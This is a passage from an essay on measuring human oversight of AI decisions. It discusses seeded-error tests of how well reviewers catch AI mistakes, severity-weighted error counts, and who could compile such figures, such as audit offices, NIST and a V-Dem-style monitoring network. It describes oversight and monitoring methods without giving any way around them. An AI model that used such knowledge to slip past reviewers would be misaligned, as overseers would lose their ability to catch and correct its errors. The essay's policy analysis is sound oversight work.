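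Two seeded-error tests make the comparison possible for a single task. The first uses the same kinds of error every year and shows whether reviewers have kept their skills. The second uses errors typical of the newest system and shows whether those skills are still sufficient. If reviewers catch 80 percent of the planted errors in both tests in 2027, but in 2029 catch 80 percent in the first and 55 percent in the second, they are as good as before and the job has become harder.

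A growing gap does not prove that control is inadequate, because existing safeguards may have been stronger than necessary. A better system may also need less correction. If a system is wrong in 5 percent of cases and reviewers catch 80 percent of the errors, 1,000 of every 100,000 cases end in a wrong decision. If its successor is wrong in only 1 percent of cases and reviewers catch half of the errors, the number falls to 500. The catch rate has dropped, but fewer people are harmed, provided the remaining errors are no more serious. An analyst should publish the number of missed errors, weighted by severity, alongside the catch rate.

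This approach works less well for frontier models, because nobody can plant errors typical of an undiscovered capability. The comparison for these models will depend more on expert judgement, with all the problems of the democracy ratings.

### Who could compile the figures

Governments and developers hold most of the data, and both have an interest in how the figures look. Moon and Boudreaux suggest that bodies such as America's National Institute of Standards and Technology could include the human share of decision-making power in their measures of AI risk. These bodies have the expertise, but a government that was weakening oversight could stop them from publishing the results.

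*Signals in the Noise* argues for an international monitoring network independent of AI developers, and says the most valuable step towards one is steady funding from outside the industry. Philanthropists could pay to start the network now. The paper rates procurement records, budgets and regulatory filings as easy to collect and moderately useful for detecting institutions drifting away from human control. Many of the most informative records, such as developers' internal logs, are not public.

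V-Dem shows that an independent network can cover the world with a small central staff. Its headquarters at the University of Gothenburg had 14 staff in 2025, and more than 4,200 scholars and other experts contribute to its data on 202 countries and territories, according to the V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026*. Public research councils and a private foundation have funded some of its researchers. But this approach is harder to apply to AI oversight, because outside experts can't see how long a caseworker spent on a file, whereas V-Dem's experts can see whether a newspaper has closed.

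National audit offices are better placed to collect that kind of data, because many have a legal right to see agencies' records and report to parliament. Even so, Sweden's auditors had to rely on estimates of the number of automated decisions. It would be sensible for audit offices to collect the non-public figures and for universities in several countries to combine them with public ones. If one government cut its contribution, the others would still have the earlier data and the method.

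Funders can also introduce bias. A philanthropist who expects AI to cause a catastrophe may prefer figures that show a decline in oversight, and a ministry may prefer figures that do not. Publishing the raw answers and the calculations would let people with the opposite view check the result. The data should also include refusals, because an agency that answers in 2027 and refuses in 2028 has reduced what outsiders can see.
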